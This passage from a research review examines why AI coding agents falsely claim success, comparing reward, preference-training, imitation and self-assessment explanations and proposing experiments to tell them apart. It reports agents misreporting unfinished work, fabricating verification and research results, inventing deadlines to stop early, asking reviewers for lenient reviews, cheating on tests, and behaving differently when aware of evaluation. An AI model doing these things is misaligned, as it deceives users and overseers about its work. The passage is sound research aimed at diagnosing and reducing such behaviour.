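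Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. To compare wrong answers fairly, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training therefore made the model's wrong answers more convincing.

The question-answering experiments support the preference explanation. One of the two rewards came from Chatbot Arena, a website where ordinary users compare answers from two models, and nobody designed that reward to encourage deception. The trained models defended wrong answers by selecting or inventing evidence from the passage. An invented quotation that supports an answer is quite similar to an invented test result that supports a bug fix. In both cases, the evaluator could check the claim but often doesn't have the time.

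The experiment with programs is less relevant to preference training than it looks, because it used a weak verifiable reward instead of a preference model. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a preference model, so they rewarded the language model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because the evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. The reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as one evaluator's verdicts predicted another's (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

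The model learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the tests evaluators thought of. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. The evaluators judged only the code, so no report could have misled them.

This suggests another way rewards could lead to false claims. Coding agents also check their work with a few simple tests, so if training selects for faults that simple tests miss, the agent is likely to miss them too. It would then report success sincerely, and its awareness of its own mistakes would be hard to improve. The false claim would result directly from poor self-assessment, which would itself result from a weak grader.

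Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's activations. The method they used had almost perfectly detected a deliberately planted tendency to write flawed code (AUROC 99.3%), but it did no better than chance on their own models. The model with the planted flaw had learned to write bad code in response to a trigger, so its activations may have contained a clear signal of this behavior. Wen and colleagues' models may have had no such signal, because nothing in their training required them to distinguish convincing answers from correct ones. A detector of false success claims that is trained on models instructed to lie may therefore fail on models that mislead without such instructions.

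### Imitation and the stages of training

The imitation explanation has the least experimental support. A direct test would give one model the same failed runs to report after pretraining, after training on demonstrations and after reinforcement learning, and count the false claims at each stage. None of the experiments described so far does this. Højmark and colleagues' four checkpoints all come from the reinforcement learning run. NVIDIA compared how well Nemotron solved tasks and checked its work before and after extra reinforcement learning. Halstead and Westover did count false assurances, but o1-preview and o1 may have differed in more than one stage of training.

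Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Applying it to false claims could help separate the versions of the reward explanation, but it couldn't show how much of the habit the model had already learned from pretraining and demonstrations.

The best available evidence on whether agents copy what programmers do, even when it doesn't help them, concerns the tests agents write rather than their reports. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The instructions recommended testing but let the agent decide whether to write new test files. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% of its attempts and solved 63.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2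 wrote them in only 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

Those two models differ in many ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four of the models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. Depending on the model, agents started or stopped writing them as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks. The number of tasks each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant.

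If writing test files makes so little difference, agents may do it mainly because programmers do. Rewarding agents for solving tasks wouldn't necessarily remove the habit, just as it doesn't systematically correct the wording of their reports. However, Chen and colleagues changed the instructions and not the training, so their results don't show where the habit came from. Developers may have rewarded it directly, or it may have helped agents solve training tasks, as it seems to have done for Nemotron.

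Chen and colleagues' data also suggest that the agents' own tests gave little warning of failure. When agents ran their new test files, the command ended in an error 19.75% of the time on tasks they solved and 21.32% of the time on tasks they failed, a difference that isn't statistically significant. These figures include test runs from before the agent had finished its fix, and some of the errors had other causes, so they don't measure how well a final check works.

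The content of the test files may help explain this. In the files from the five models that wrote enough tests to compare, statements that print a value outnumbered those that check whether a value is right. A script that only prints values will usually finish without an error whether or not they are correct. An agent that runs such a script can truthfully report that it tested the fix, but it has little basis for claiming that the fix works unless it read the printed values carefully.

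## What attempted fixes show about the cause

Developers and users have tried to stop false success claims by rewarding admissions of failure, asking for separate confessions, checking reports automatically and rewriting instructions. A fix helps distinguish the explanations only if at least one of them predicts that it will fail. For example, rewarding honest reports should weaken a habit of claiming success, whether the agent learned it from graders, raters or people's write-ups, but should help much less if the agent can't detect its own failures.

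### Rewarding admissions of failure

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card traces deception to both pretraining and fallible graders but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. OpenAI didn't need that estimate for its remedy, which was to give the model tasks it could not fully complete and reward it for saying so. Some were coding tasks that were far too large or that the model had to attempt without network or hardware access. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or removed something the request depended on, such as an image.

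OpenAI then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle: deceptive responses | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Browsing with broken tools: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about a missing image: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Unanswerable questions: failures to abstain | 56% | 47% | 16% |

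The missing images are the hardest result for poor self-assessment to explain. A model that receives no image has all the information it needs to say so, yet o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time. Because o3 already had that information, the training can at most have taught GPT-5 to check whether an image was there.

It is harder to explain why deception fell more on some tasks than on others. It fell least on the unanswerable questions, which come from a public benchmark and resemble the training tasks least, so the model may have learned honest responses to particular situations. But the improvement also tended to be larger where the problem was easier to notice. A missing image is obvious, while an agent blocked in a coding task may believe that its workaround succeeded, and a model may not notice a false premise in a question at all. If this explains the differences, the training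 removed much of the deception that the model could recognise, and some of the remaining false claims are honest mistakes.

The comparison also isn't a controlled experiment, because the card has no version of GPT-5 trained without the impossible tasks. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to be less sycophantic as well, using a sycophancy score as a reward signal, and worked on reducing hallucinations, so the preference explanation could account for some of the improvement.

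In conversations representative of ordinary use, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The model in Google's accidental penalty run stopped mentioning its shortcuts, but a similar change is probably not the main reason for GPT-5's lower rate, because OpenAI later found that GPT-5's reasoning was on average more revealing to monitors than o3's.

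### Why the improvement did not reach file reviews

The three GPT-5.6 models came out eleven months after GPT-5. In OverclaimBench's file reviews, they left files untouched in 219 runs and disclosed this in only 14. Smyth and colleagues report that they misled the user in the other 93.6%. The nine models from other developers misled the user in about 75% of such runs.

GPT-5.6 made explicit false claims slightly less often than those other models (48% of incomplete reviews versus 55%), but it failed to mention that the review was incomplete more than twice as often (45% versus 21%). Training that penalized false statements more reliably than omissions could produce this pattern. But Grok-4.6 had an even higher omission rate, so differences in harness or house style could explain the pattern just as well.

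The 93.6% may mean that honesty training generalises poorly, or that the two kinds of task require different admissions. In OpenAI's impossible tasks, an agent could excuse its failure by reporting an obstacle outside its control. Nothing was broken in the file reviews, so an honest agent would have had to admit that it skipped work it could have done. An agent could learn to report every obstacle it meets without learning to admit this. OpenAI's training did include tasks that were too large, which are closer to a review of 519 documents, but these were also designed to be beyond the model's ability.

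Rewarding admissions of failure on feasible tasks too could teach the agent to give up, unless the reward depended on whether the agent's report matched the transcript, which the grader would then need to see. The training may therefore have failed to produce a more general honesty because of limits on what OpenAI could safely reward, rather than because the model couldn't learn it.

There is also some evidence that fixes generalise poorly. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reward hacking led to misalignment, which standard safety training removed in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones. Smyth and colleagues cite this result and doubt that any narrow correction will be enough while the rest of training keeps rewarding the appearance of completion. OpenAI may also have changed its mix of training tasks between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6.

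The difference between tasks can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, still misreported some tasks with broken tools. OpenAI examined cases that a monitor had missed when it could read only the model's reasoning. In these cases, Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable. It often treated the failure as temporary, looked for a workaround or planned to be transparent, and then presented unverified work as completed in its final response. When Sol planned to be honest and then misreported its work, a habit of claiming success in final reports is a better explanation than ignorance or a deliberate plan to deceive. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the cases followed this pattern.

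### False completion claims in newer models

In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But in simulated coding work inside OpenAI, it more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI also saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, though it knew it had not. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is partly responsible, and found that instructions emphasising persistence could strengthen these effects. That finding fits a pressure to appear successful better than poor self-assessment, since telling a model to keep going doesn't make it worse at judging its work.

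OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a large improvement over Sol. One test counts misleading statements in the final response to a coding task, including false reports of completed actions and verification. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to acknowledge this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the improvement in ordinary work could be quite different. On 54,218 replayed tasks from OpenAI's own coding traffic, flags for milder misbehaviour, a category that includes overclaiming, fell by 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%.

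Astra is a poor test of the explanations because OpenAI changed so much at once. The card credits alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data, which addresses imitation, to grading in reinforcement learning, which addresses bad rewards.

The decline in flags may also be partly an artefact of the testing. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed tasks by judging the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Astra also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour. In separate tests, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned being evaluated so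 often that Apollo doesn't regard the low rate as substantial evidence of alignment.

### Asking for a separate confession

*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's confession training rewarded confessions for honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task, and that the models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour. Under this training, admitting misbehaviour did not lower the model's reward.

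If agents hide failures because admitting them loses reward or approval, they should admit them when that penalty is removed. The imitation explanation predicts much the same, since commit messages and pull requests rarely contain confessions to copy. Only poor self-assessment predicts that confessions will often miss the problem. The low rate of missed confessions therefore counts against poor self-assessment, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI tested. It is not evidence about errors that the model hasn't noticed. The rate also means little without the rate of false confessions, because a model that confessed after every task would never miss a case.

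A correct confession, like an answer to Greenblatt's question, doesn't show what the model knew when it wrote the report, and the training may itself have taught the model to examine its record. *Split Personality Training* reduces this problem by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works, so training the adapter can't change what the main model does. But the adapter could still learn to notice evidence that the main model overlooked, so even this method doesn't establish what the main model knew.

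Confessions seem to generalise better than OpenAI's reward for admitting failure did. *Split Personality Training* describes another experiment, in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Perhaps the difference is that a model is asked to confess, whereas an agent writing a final report has to volunteer its failures. Greenblatt's models likewise admitted unfinished work only when asked. If these are separate habits, a developer could train a model to answer honestly when asked and barely change what it volunteers.

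### Checking reports against the record

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the preceding record. They based its instructions on their taxonomy of unfaithful claims, so it checks, for example, whether a test result came from the version the agent delivered. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

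| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines the share of cases a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims, and the percentages imply that about 480 were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 63 of these, and the baseline missed about 195. Unlike the baseline, FaithDetector caught an agent's false claim in one report that a list had "infinite scroll", when the user actually had to press a button to load more.

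The baseline had the same evidence and the same underlying model, so it missed many false claims for lack of direction, not for lack of information or ability. An agent writing a report could fail in the same way, without any motive to deceive. This supports a version of the self-assessment explanation in which the agent could recognise the error but doesn't carry out the right check. (The baseline was also free to mention only the problems it thought important, which probably lowered its score.)

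However, the result doesn't show that most false claims are avoidable. Yang and colleagues used the record to label the claims, so the test included only errors that a careful reader could find in it. GPT-6 Astra is also newer than the agents whose reports it checked and may detect errors that they could not.

Nobody has yet reported training an agent with FaithDetector's scores. In the earlier invented example, the reward for admitting failure had to exceed 0.26 to make honesty the better choice. If a detector accepted only 13% of false claims, as FaithDetector's results suggest, a reward of about 0.08 would be enough. But training would still reward the false claims that the detector missed, and Yang and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade it.

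One proposal is to score the report separately from the task. Testing that score would mean comparing three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is faithful and one that hedges too much. The hedging report matters because an agent can avoid every false claim by claiming nothing. A faithful correction of the tooltip report, for instance, would keep the locations that the agent had updated and flag only the chart.

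### Checklists and reviewers

Users can change the process around a model even when they can't retrain it. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes adding one safeguard after another to long runs by Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often ignored written instructions to be thorough and resist stopping early. An exit checklist that made them review whether they had done everything helped somewhat, and making them launch a separate reviewer helped further. The final setup, which mostly solved the problem, also had an outer agent that split the work into smaller tasks and assigned anything missing to a new worker.

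Telling the agent what was missing often didn't get it to finish the task, which suggests it hadn't simply lost track of it. When a reviewer pointed out a missing part, the agent cited time constraints that didn't exist or called the gap a documented limitation. It sometimes fixed a few problems from the checklist and skipped the rest. It also used a budget as an excuse to stop, so Greenblatt suggests setting budgets higher than one would otherwise want.

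These excuses point to pressure to stop early, because the agent had just been told what remained and still looked for a reason to stop. Smaller tasks and fresh workers would relieve that pressure, but they would also help an agent confused by a long context, so their success doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The agent could have learned when to stop from rewards and how to word its excuses by imitating people, who do run out of time and often leave things for "future work" in their write-ups. Its invented deadlines resemble o3's claim to have spent a weekend reading.

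The safeguards made the work slower and added bloat. For Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist seemed to make performance worse overall, because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. Without one, it often skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt found no prompt that reliably produced something in between.

Reviewers also accepted the workers' misleading write-ups, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Reviewers did better with specific instructions, much as reviewers looking for bugs were less overconfident than ordinary ones. When the workers wrote the reviewers' instructions, they sometimes asked for a less critical review.

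Greenblatt found that the reviewers' ratings could correlate poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their results looked better but accomplished less. Like Advani's judges, these reviewers would encourage overstatement if a developer used them as graders. However, Greenblatt's experience can't show that Anthropic trained with graders this easy to fool.

### Making inaction count as success

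A cleaner test comes from a neighbouring problem. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after applying the correct fix to the code. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from tests and documentation. Agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and harness. Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two models and measured how often each correctly left the code unchanged:

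| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. It should have helped if they made these changes because they hadn't recognised that the bug was gone. Sonnet usually did recognise this, which explains why the instruction didn't help it. According to a language model that classified its transcripts, Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs when told only to reproduce and fix it, and in 81.0% when it also had permission to do nothing. With that permission, it left the code alone 15 percentage points more often, even though the recognition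 rate was almost the same.

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the agents' idea of success matters more here than their ability to recognise a fixed bug. They suspect reinforcement learning, because training tasks mostly require a change. This would be goal misgeneralization, since an agent rewarded only when it writes a patch wouldn't learn when a patch is unnecessary. Imitating pull requests would produce the same bias towards making changes, because every pull request proposes one. A tendency to accept whatever the user assumes, which Gloaguen and colleagues call "task-level sycophancy", would also produce this bias. Changing the instructions can't show which of these three explanations is right, because it doesn't change the training.

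The instruction that had succeeded earlier, which allowed agents to do nothing, made results worse when the code still needed fixing. In 150 further tasks, the code contained a wrong or incomplete fix from a weaker model. Given only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the agents were told they could leave the code unchanged, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The agents couldn't reliably distinguish a bad fix from a good one, and the instruction made them more willing to accept both.

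Gloaguen and colleagues measured edits, not final reports, but reports could involve the same trade-off. Telling an agent that a partial result is acceptable should help if it has identified which part is missing, but otherwise might only make it stop sooner.

### Choosing a remedy

Smyth and colleagues distinguish what a grader can inspect from how finely it assigns feedback. Even a grader that sees the transcript may leave a false claim unpunished if it gives the whole run a single score. A separate score for the report would make the claim costly, but this would help only if the agent could have known that it was false. Each of the other remedies also depends on the cause:

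| Main cause | Remedy | How it would disappoint if the cause were another |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in reinforcement learning | Graders that see the transcript and score the report separately | If agents can't judge their work, false action claims would fall, but sincere false outcome claims would remain or turn into blanket hedging. |
| Preference training | Comparisons in which raters know which claims the record supports | If reinforcement learning is the cause, a later stage with fallible graders would bring the false claims back. |
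| Imitation | Demonstrations that include accurately reported failures | If rewards are the cause, reinforcement learning would wear the new habit away. If agents can't judge their work, they would copy the admissions without knowing when to make them. |
| Poor self-assessment | Better tests, bug-seeking review and training in calibration | If rewards or preferences are the cause, agents would know more about their failures and still not report them. |

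## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

A developer needs to know the cause to choose among these remedies, but most of the training changes and fixes so far altered too many things at once to identify it. Five experiments with tighter controls could narrow it down. Researchers have already run partial versions of them, mostly on small models or on tasks other than coding.

### Comparing the stages of an open model

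Some developers release checkpoints from every stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, has published OLMo 2 models after pretraining, fine-tuning on demonstrations, preference training and reinforcement learning. Researchers could give all four checkpoints the same failed runs and, for each one, separately count false claims about actions and false claims about outcomes.

A base model can't reliably operate tools, so another agent should do the tasks first. The researchers would cut each transcript just before the final report and have every checkpoint write the report after a neutral heading such as "Summary of the work". Sample reports in the prompt would help the base model with the format, but they would also teach it how to report. Some of the runs should be successes, because otherwise a checkpoint that always reported failure would look honest.

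Experiments could use OverclaimBench to measure false claims about actions, since Smyth and colleagues work out from the tool calls which files an agent saw. Hidden tests can show whether claims about outcomes are true. Small open models would need shorter file reviews that fit in their context windows.

A jump in false success claims at one training stage would suggest a cause but not prove it. Recent pretraining text probably includes reports written by earlier AI agents, so a base model could copy a habit that another model learned from rewards.

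*SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, made a related comparison between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Qwen3.5 model. Under ordinary prompting, the two versions were almost equally over-optimistic, so later training probably didn't create that optimism. But the models were judging other people's proposals, not their own work.

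In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a Qwen model on tool-use tasks, one with demonstrations and the other with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning version was better at working out what a tool did from its description, but it still tended to miss when a task was unsolvable. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards that encouraged only completion. They measured refusals rather than reports, and their starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison provides little evidence about where a reporting habit begins.

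### Changing only what the grader sees

To test the reward explanation directly, researchers could train three groups of agents from the same checkpoint on the same tasks. In one group, hidden tests would supply the whole reward. In the other two, the tests would supply half and a model grader the rest. The grader would have the same instructions in both groups, but would see only the final report in one and the whole transcript in the other. All three groups need the tests because rewarding agents only for their reports would do little to teach them to code.

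If graders that read reports cause false claims, the agents with the report-only grader should make the most false claims. The transcript grader should reduce false claims about actions in particular. The tests-only group's rate of false claims should stay close to its starting rate on average, because a reward that ignores the report doesn't systematically favor true or false claims.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, ran a small version of the tests-only group. They taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to admit failure on arithmetic puzzles, then trained it 20 separate times, rewarding it only for solving them. The starting model admitted 67.7% of its failures. After training, the average was 62.8%, with ten runs above the starting rate and ten below. This is roughly what one would expect if the reward favoured neither admitting failure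 nor claiming success.

Across individual runs, however, the share of failures that a model admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, while the share of puzzles solved ranged only from 34.0% to 49.0%. Explicit false claims of success followed 9% to 28% of failures. Feng and colleagues could move the admission rate between 18.6% and 84.8% by changing how the computer divided up the calculations, which altered only rounding errors.

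One of their results seems to contradict the neutral average, but probably doesn't. In groups with both solved and failed attempts, the penalty for failing also applied to the words that admitted the failure. Exempting those words from the penalty raised admissions by 19 points in a pilot with three pairs of training runs. But failed attempts that end silently are penalized too, so exempting only the admissions probably created a bias toward admitting failure rather than removing a bias against it.

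With this much drift, training one model per grader would show almost nothing. A range of 65 points over 20 runs suggests a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.17. To detect a difference $\delta$ of 15 points between two groups with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it if it exists), researchers would need roughly

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.17^2}{0.15^2} \approx 20$$

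training runs for each grader. The spread could be quite different in a large coding agent. Feng and colleagues reduced it by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts, but in this experiment such a penalty would also hold back the very change a grader might cause.

### Scoring two reports on the same failure

Testing whether graders reward overclaiming takes much less compute, because it needs no training. Researchers would collect a few hundred failed patches and write two reports for each, one honest and one claiming success, matched in length, tone and formatting. Yang and colleagues propose a similar comparison with a third report that hedges too much. Preference models and model judges would then score every report, once without the transcript and once with it.

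If graders score the honest report higher even without seeing the transcript, they are unlikely to have taught agents to overclaim. A higher score for the false report would show that this kind of grading rewards overclaiming, although the developer of a particular agent may have used better graders.

Advani has the closest results, on customer-service runs. One comparison used only failed runs, in which some agents had claimed success and others had admitted failure. Across 25 combinations of judge and prompt, the judge found a random false success more suspicious than a random admitted failure only 18% to 30% of the time. A judge has good reason to believe an agent that says it failed, so this isn't simply a mistake, but it still penalizes honesty unless the developer rewards honesty separately.

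The gap also remained when Advani removed the closing message, or everything the agent had written. The two kinds of run must therefore have differed in the work as well as the wording, so paired reports on the same patch would be more informative. Advani's rewritten closings come closest to this, but Advani didn't test preference models.

The closing messages may make graders less accurate. Four of the five judges were slightly better at telling false successes from real ones when they couldn't see the message.

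### Demonstrations with and without admitted failures

The simplest test of imitation is to fine-tune one model on passing runs that all end in success reports, and another on the same number of runs, half of which fail and end by accurately reporting the failure. If models copy their reporting habits from their training data, the second model should make far fewer false claims of success.

But these training sets also differ in the work they contain. *Terminal-World* (2026), which describes a method for generating training tasks for command-line agents, found that suppressing failed runs lowered the trained agent's performance. A third model should therefore train on the same failed runs with the final reports left out of the training targets, so that it learns from the same work but not from the admissions of failure.

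A fourth model should be trained on the same number of admissions of failure, attached to runs at random. If accurate admissions work no better than random ones, the model trained on accurate admissions has learned how often to admit failure but not when. The poor self-assessment explanation predicts this result.

The researchers would also have to check that the failures are real. In *Terminal-World*, a majority of four model judges rated the task complete in 67.7% of 300 runs that the automatic check had marked as failed. Such judges are often too lenient, but if half of those verdicts are right, about a third of the admissions of failure counted as accurate would be false.

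An older experiment on factual questions suggests that the demonstrations could matter a lot. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model responds to unfamiliar questions by defaulting to the answers that accompanied such questions in fine-tuning. Relabelling those training examples with "I don't know" changed the model's responses to unfamiliar questions. An agent that can't tell whether its run succeeded might similarly default to the endings of the failed demonstrations it was trained on.

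The researchers should then train all four models with reinforcement learning to see whether the habit lasts. Feng and colleagues tried this with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." Its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90% when nothing in the prompt determined its use. But when a marker in the prompt determined it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after training. Admissions that always follow a visible sign, such as a failing test, may therefore last longer than admissions that depend on the model's own judgement.

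### Varying how visible the failure is

The easiest way to test the poor self-assessment explanation is to change what the agent can see. Researchers would take one broken patch and prepare four versions of the last tool output. The first includes the failing test's name, the second has the failure deep in a long log, the third contains only an ambiguous warning, and the fourth shows every visible test passing even though hidden tests fail. The agent would write its report, and a fresh instance of the same model would read the same transcript and estimate the chance that the work is correct.

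Ignorance is a poor explanation if the agent claims success where the reviewer puts the chance of success at 10%, but the agent may well be sincere if the reviewer is just as optimistic. This experiment needs more than the 100 tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, because their 95% interval for how well GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers separated good patches from bad ones ran from 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.70, which would be moderately useful.

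Three benchmarks have used broken tools and either varied or fixed how visible the failure was. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into 24 multi-step tasks. Six models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% where it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected the fault. Telling agents to check each result didn't help. Kraishan could only count problems that the agents mentioned, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would be counted as having missed it.

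In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool. The tool never returned a usable value. None of the answers was dishonest when the tool reported an error. When it reported success, the share of dishonest answers ranged from 3.5% when the response was cut off to 45.3% when the value was replaced by "[REDACTED]".

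This is weaker support for poor self-assessment than it first appears, because the model could see the word "[REDACTED]" and the count includes answers that repeated such a placeholder as if it were the value. A short addition to the prompt, which required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, cut the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. The addition also listed what counts as a failure, which may have helped the model recognise one. But a general instruction to verify the result, with no failure option, only lowered the rate to 6.54%. Many of the original answers were therefore probably dishonest because the prompt offered no obvious way to report failure.

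In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) always showed the model the failure. In their original group of three models, the rate of false success claims was close to zero under neutral prompts but reached 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options. The tasks also differed between the two conditions, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But ignorance of the failure can't explain the 85.0%, because the models had been shown it.

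Agents may report a broken tool more readily than their own skipped work, so the visibility experiment should include both failures caused by a broken environment and failures caused by the agent stopping early or writing bad code. If an agent reports the broken tool but hides its own equally visible omission, lack of awareness alone doesn't explain its behavior.

Two observational results fit the idea that agents' claims of success depend on whether they can see their errors, though neither study varied how visible the errors were. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) had an agent carry out business tasks by writing code. The agent saw errors in its code but little sign of its business mistakes, and it almost always reported success. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), failed and successful command-line runs received visible error signals at similar rates, and 26% of the failed runs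 contained fabricated success. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones, which suggests that visible errors help only if the agent responds to them.

### What each explanation predicts

| Experiment | Rewards | Preference training | Imitation | Poor self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of an open model | False claims jump after reinforcement learning | False claims jump after preference training | False claims are already common after pretraining or demonstrations | False outcome claims are common at every stage and false action claims are rare |
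| Different graders | Most false claims with the report-only grader | All groups start with the habit, and tests alone don't remove it | All groups start with the habit, and tests alone don't remove it | False outcome claims fall only where agents learn to check better |
| Paired reports | Model judges prefer the false report | Preference models prefer the false report | No prediction | No prediction |
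| Demonstrations with admissions | Fewer false claims at first, but a lenient grader brings them back | Fewer false claims at first, but preference training brings them back | A large drop in false claims | Admissions increase after successes as well as failures |
| Visibility of the failure | False claims continue after explicit errors | False claims continue after explicit errors | False claims continue after explicit errors | False claims nearly vanish after explicit errors and are common where the reviewer is also fooled |

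The four explanations each predict a different result only in the stage comparison and the demonstrations experiment. The visibility experiment can rule out ignorance but can't show which habit is responsible instead, and the paired reports don't test imitation. The predictions in the rewards column assume that graders reward false reports. If the cause is goal misgeneralization instead, what the grader sees should make little difference. Researchers could check for this by including test tasks much longer than those in training.

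### How many runs an experiment needs

Suppose one agent makes false claims in 40% of its failed runs and another in 25%. To detect this difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of failed runs per agent is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 152$$

where $p_1 = 0.40$, $p_2 = 0.25$ and $\bar p$ is their average. Successful runs don't count towards the 152. If each agent fails 65% of the time, the researchers need about 234 runs of each.

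The comparison needs more failed runs if several share a task, because false claims are more common on some tasks than others. With $m$ failed runs per task and a correlation $\rho$ between runs on the same task, the number required grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For $\rho = 0.2$, four runs per task raise it to about 243, and twenty raise it to about 730. For a given number of runs, it is therefore better to use more tasks than to repeat each one more often. Giving both agents the same tasks offsets some of the increase, because part of each task's effect cancels out.

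These numbers apply to comparisons between two finished models. The 20 or so training runs per grader are still needed, because outcomes vary greatly between runs and thousands of reports from one run describe only one outcome.

### Why removing one cause at a time can mislead

Training that improves an agent also changes which tasks it fails, so the share of failures it claims as successes can change even if it reports each kind of failure as before. Suppose an agent fails 40 tasks with obvious errors and 20 with hidden ones, and claims success after 20% of the obvious failures and 90% of the hidden ones. That gives 26 false claims in 60 failures, or 43%. If training eliminates 30 of the obvious failures and those two rates stay the same, the agent makes 20 false claims in 30 failures, or 67%. Having every model report on the same set of failed runs avoids this problem, as long as the models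 treat another agent's transcript as their own.

A model may also recognise the experiment as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in an example from Højmark and colleagues. If one kind of training makes models more alert to tests, that training could appear to make them more honest. Realistic tasks reduce this risk, and researchers can check whether the difference between groups remains in runs where the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test.

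The causes may also overlap, in which case removing one at a time to see what changes (an ablation) can make each look almost harmless. Suppose agents make false claims after 20% of failures with neither success-only demonstrations nor a lenient grader, 60% with either one alone, and 65% with both. Starting from an agent with both, removing either cause lowers the rate by only 5 points, but removing both lowers it by 45.

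A factorial design would reveal this by training agents under all four combinations. It also needs fewer runs, because each one contributes to the estimate for both causes. If results vary as much as they did in Feng and colleagues' experiment, about 10 runs per combination, or 40 in total, could detect a 15-point average effect of either cause, while two separate experiments would need about 80. Eight runs per combination would be roughly enough to detect an overlap as large as the one in this example.

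### Who could run these experiments

Outsiders can run the paired-report and visibility experiments now, and short coding tasks can be very cheap. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes 600 runs of impossible coding tasks on five models that cost $14.23 in total. Long file reviews would cost much more. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 runs and reported the contradictory test in 238. The other three models cheated in 264 of 360 runs and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of the runs where they cheated.

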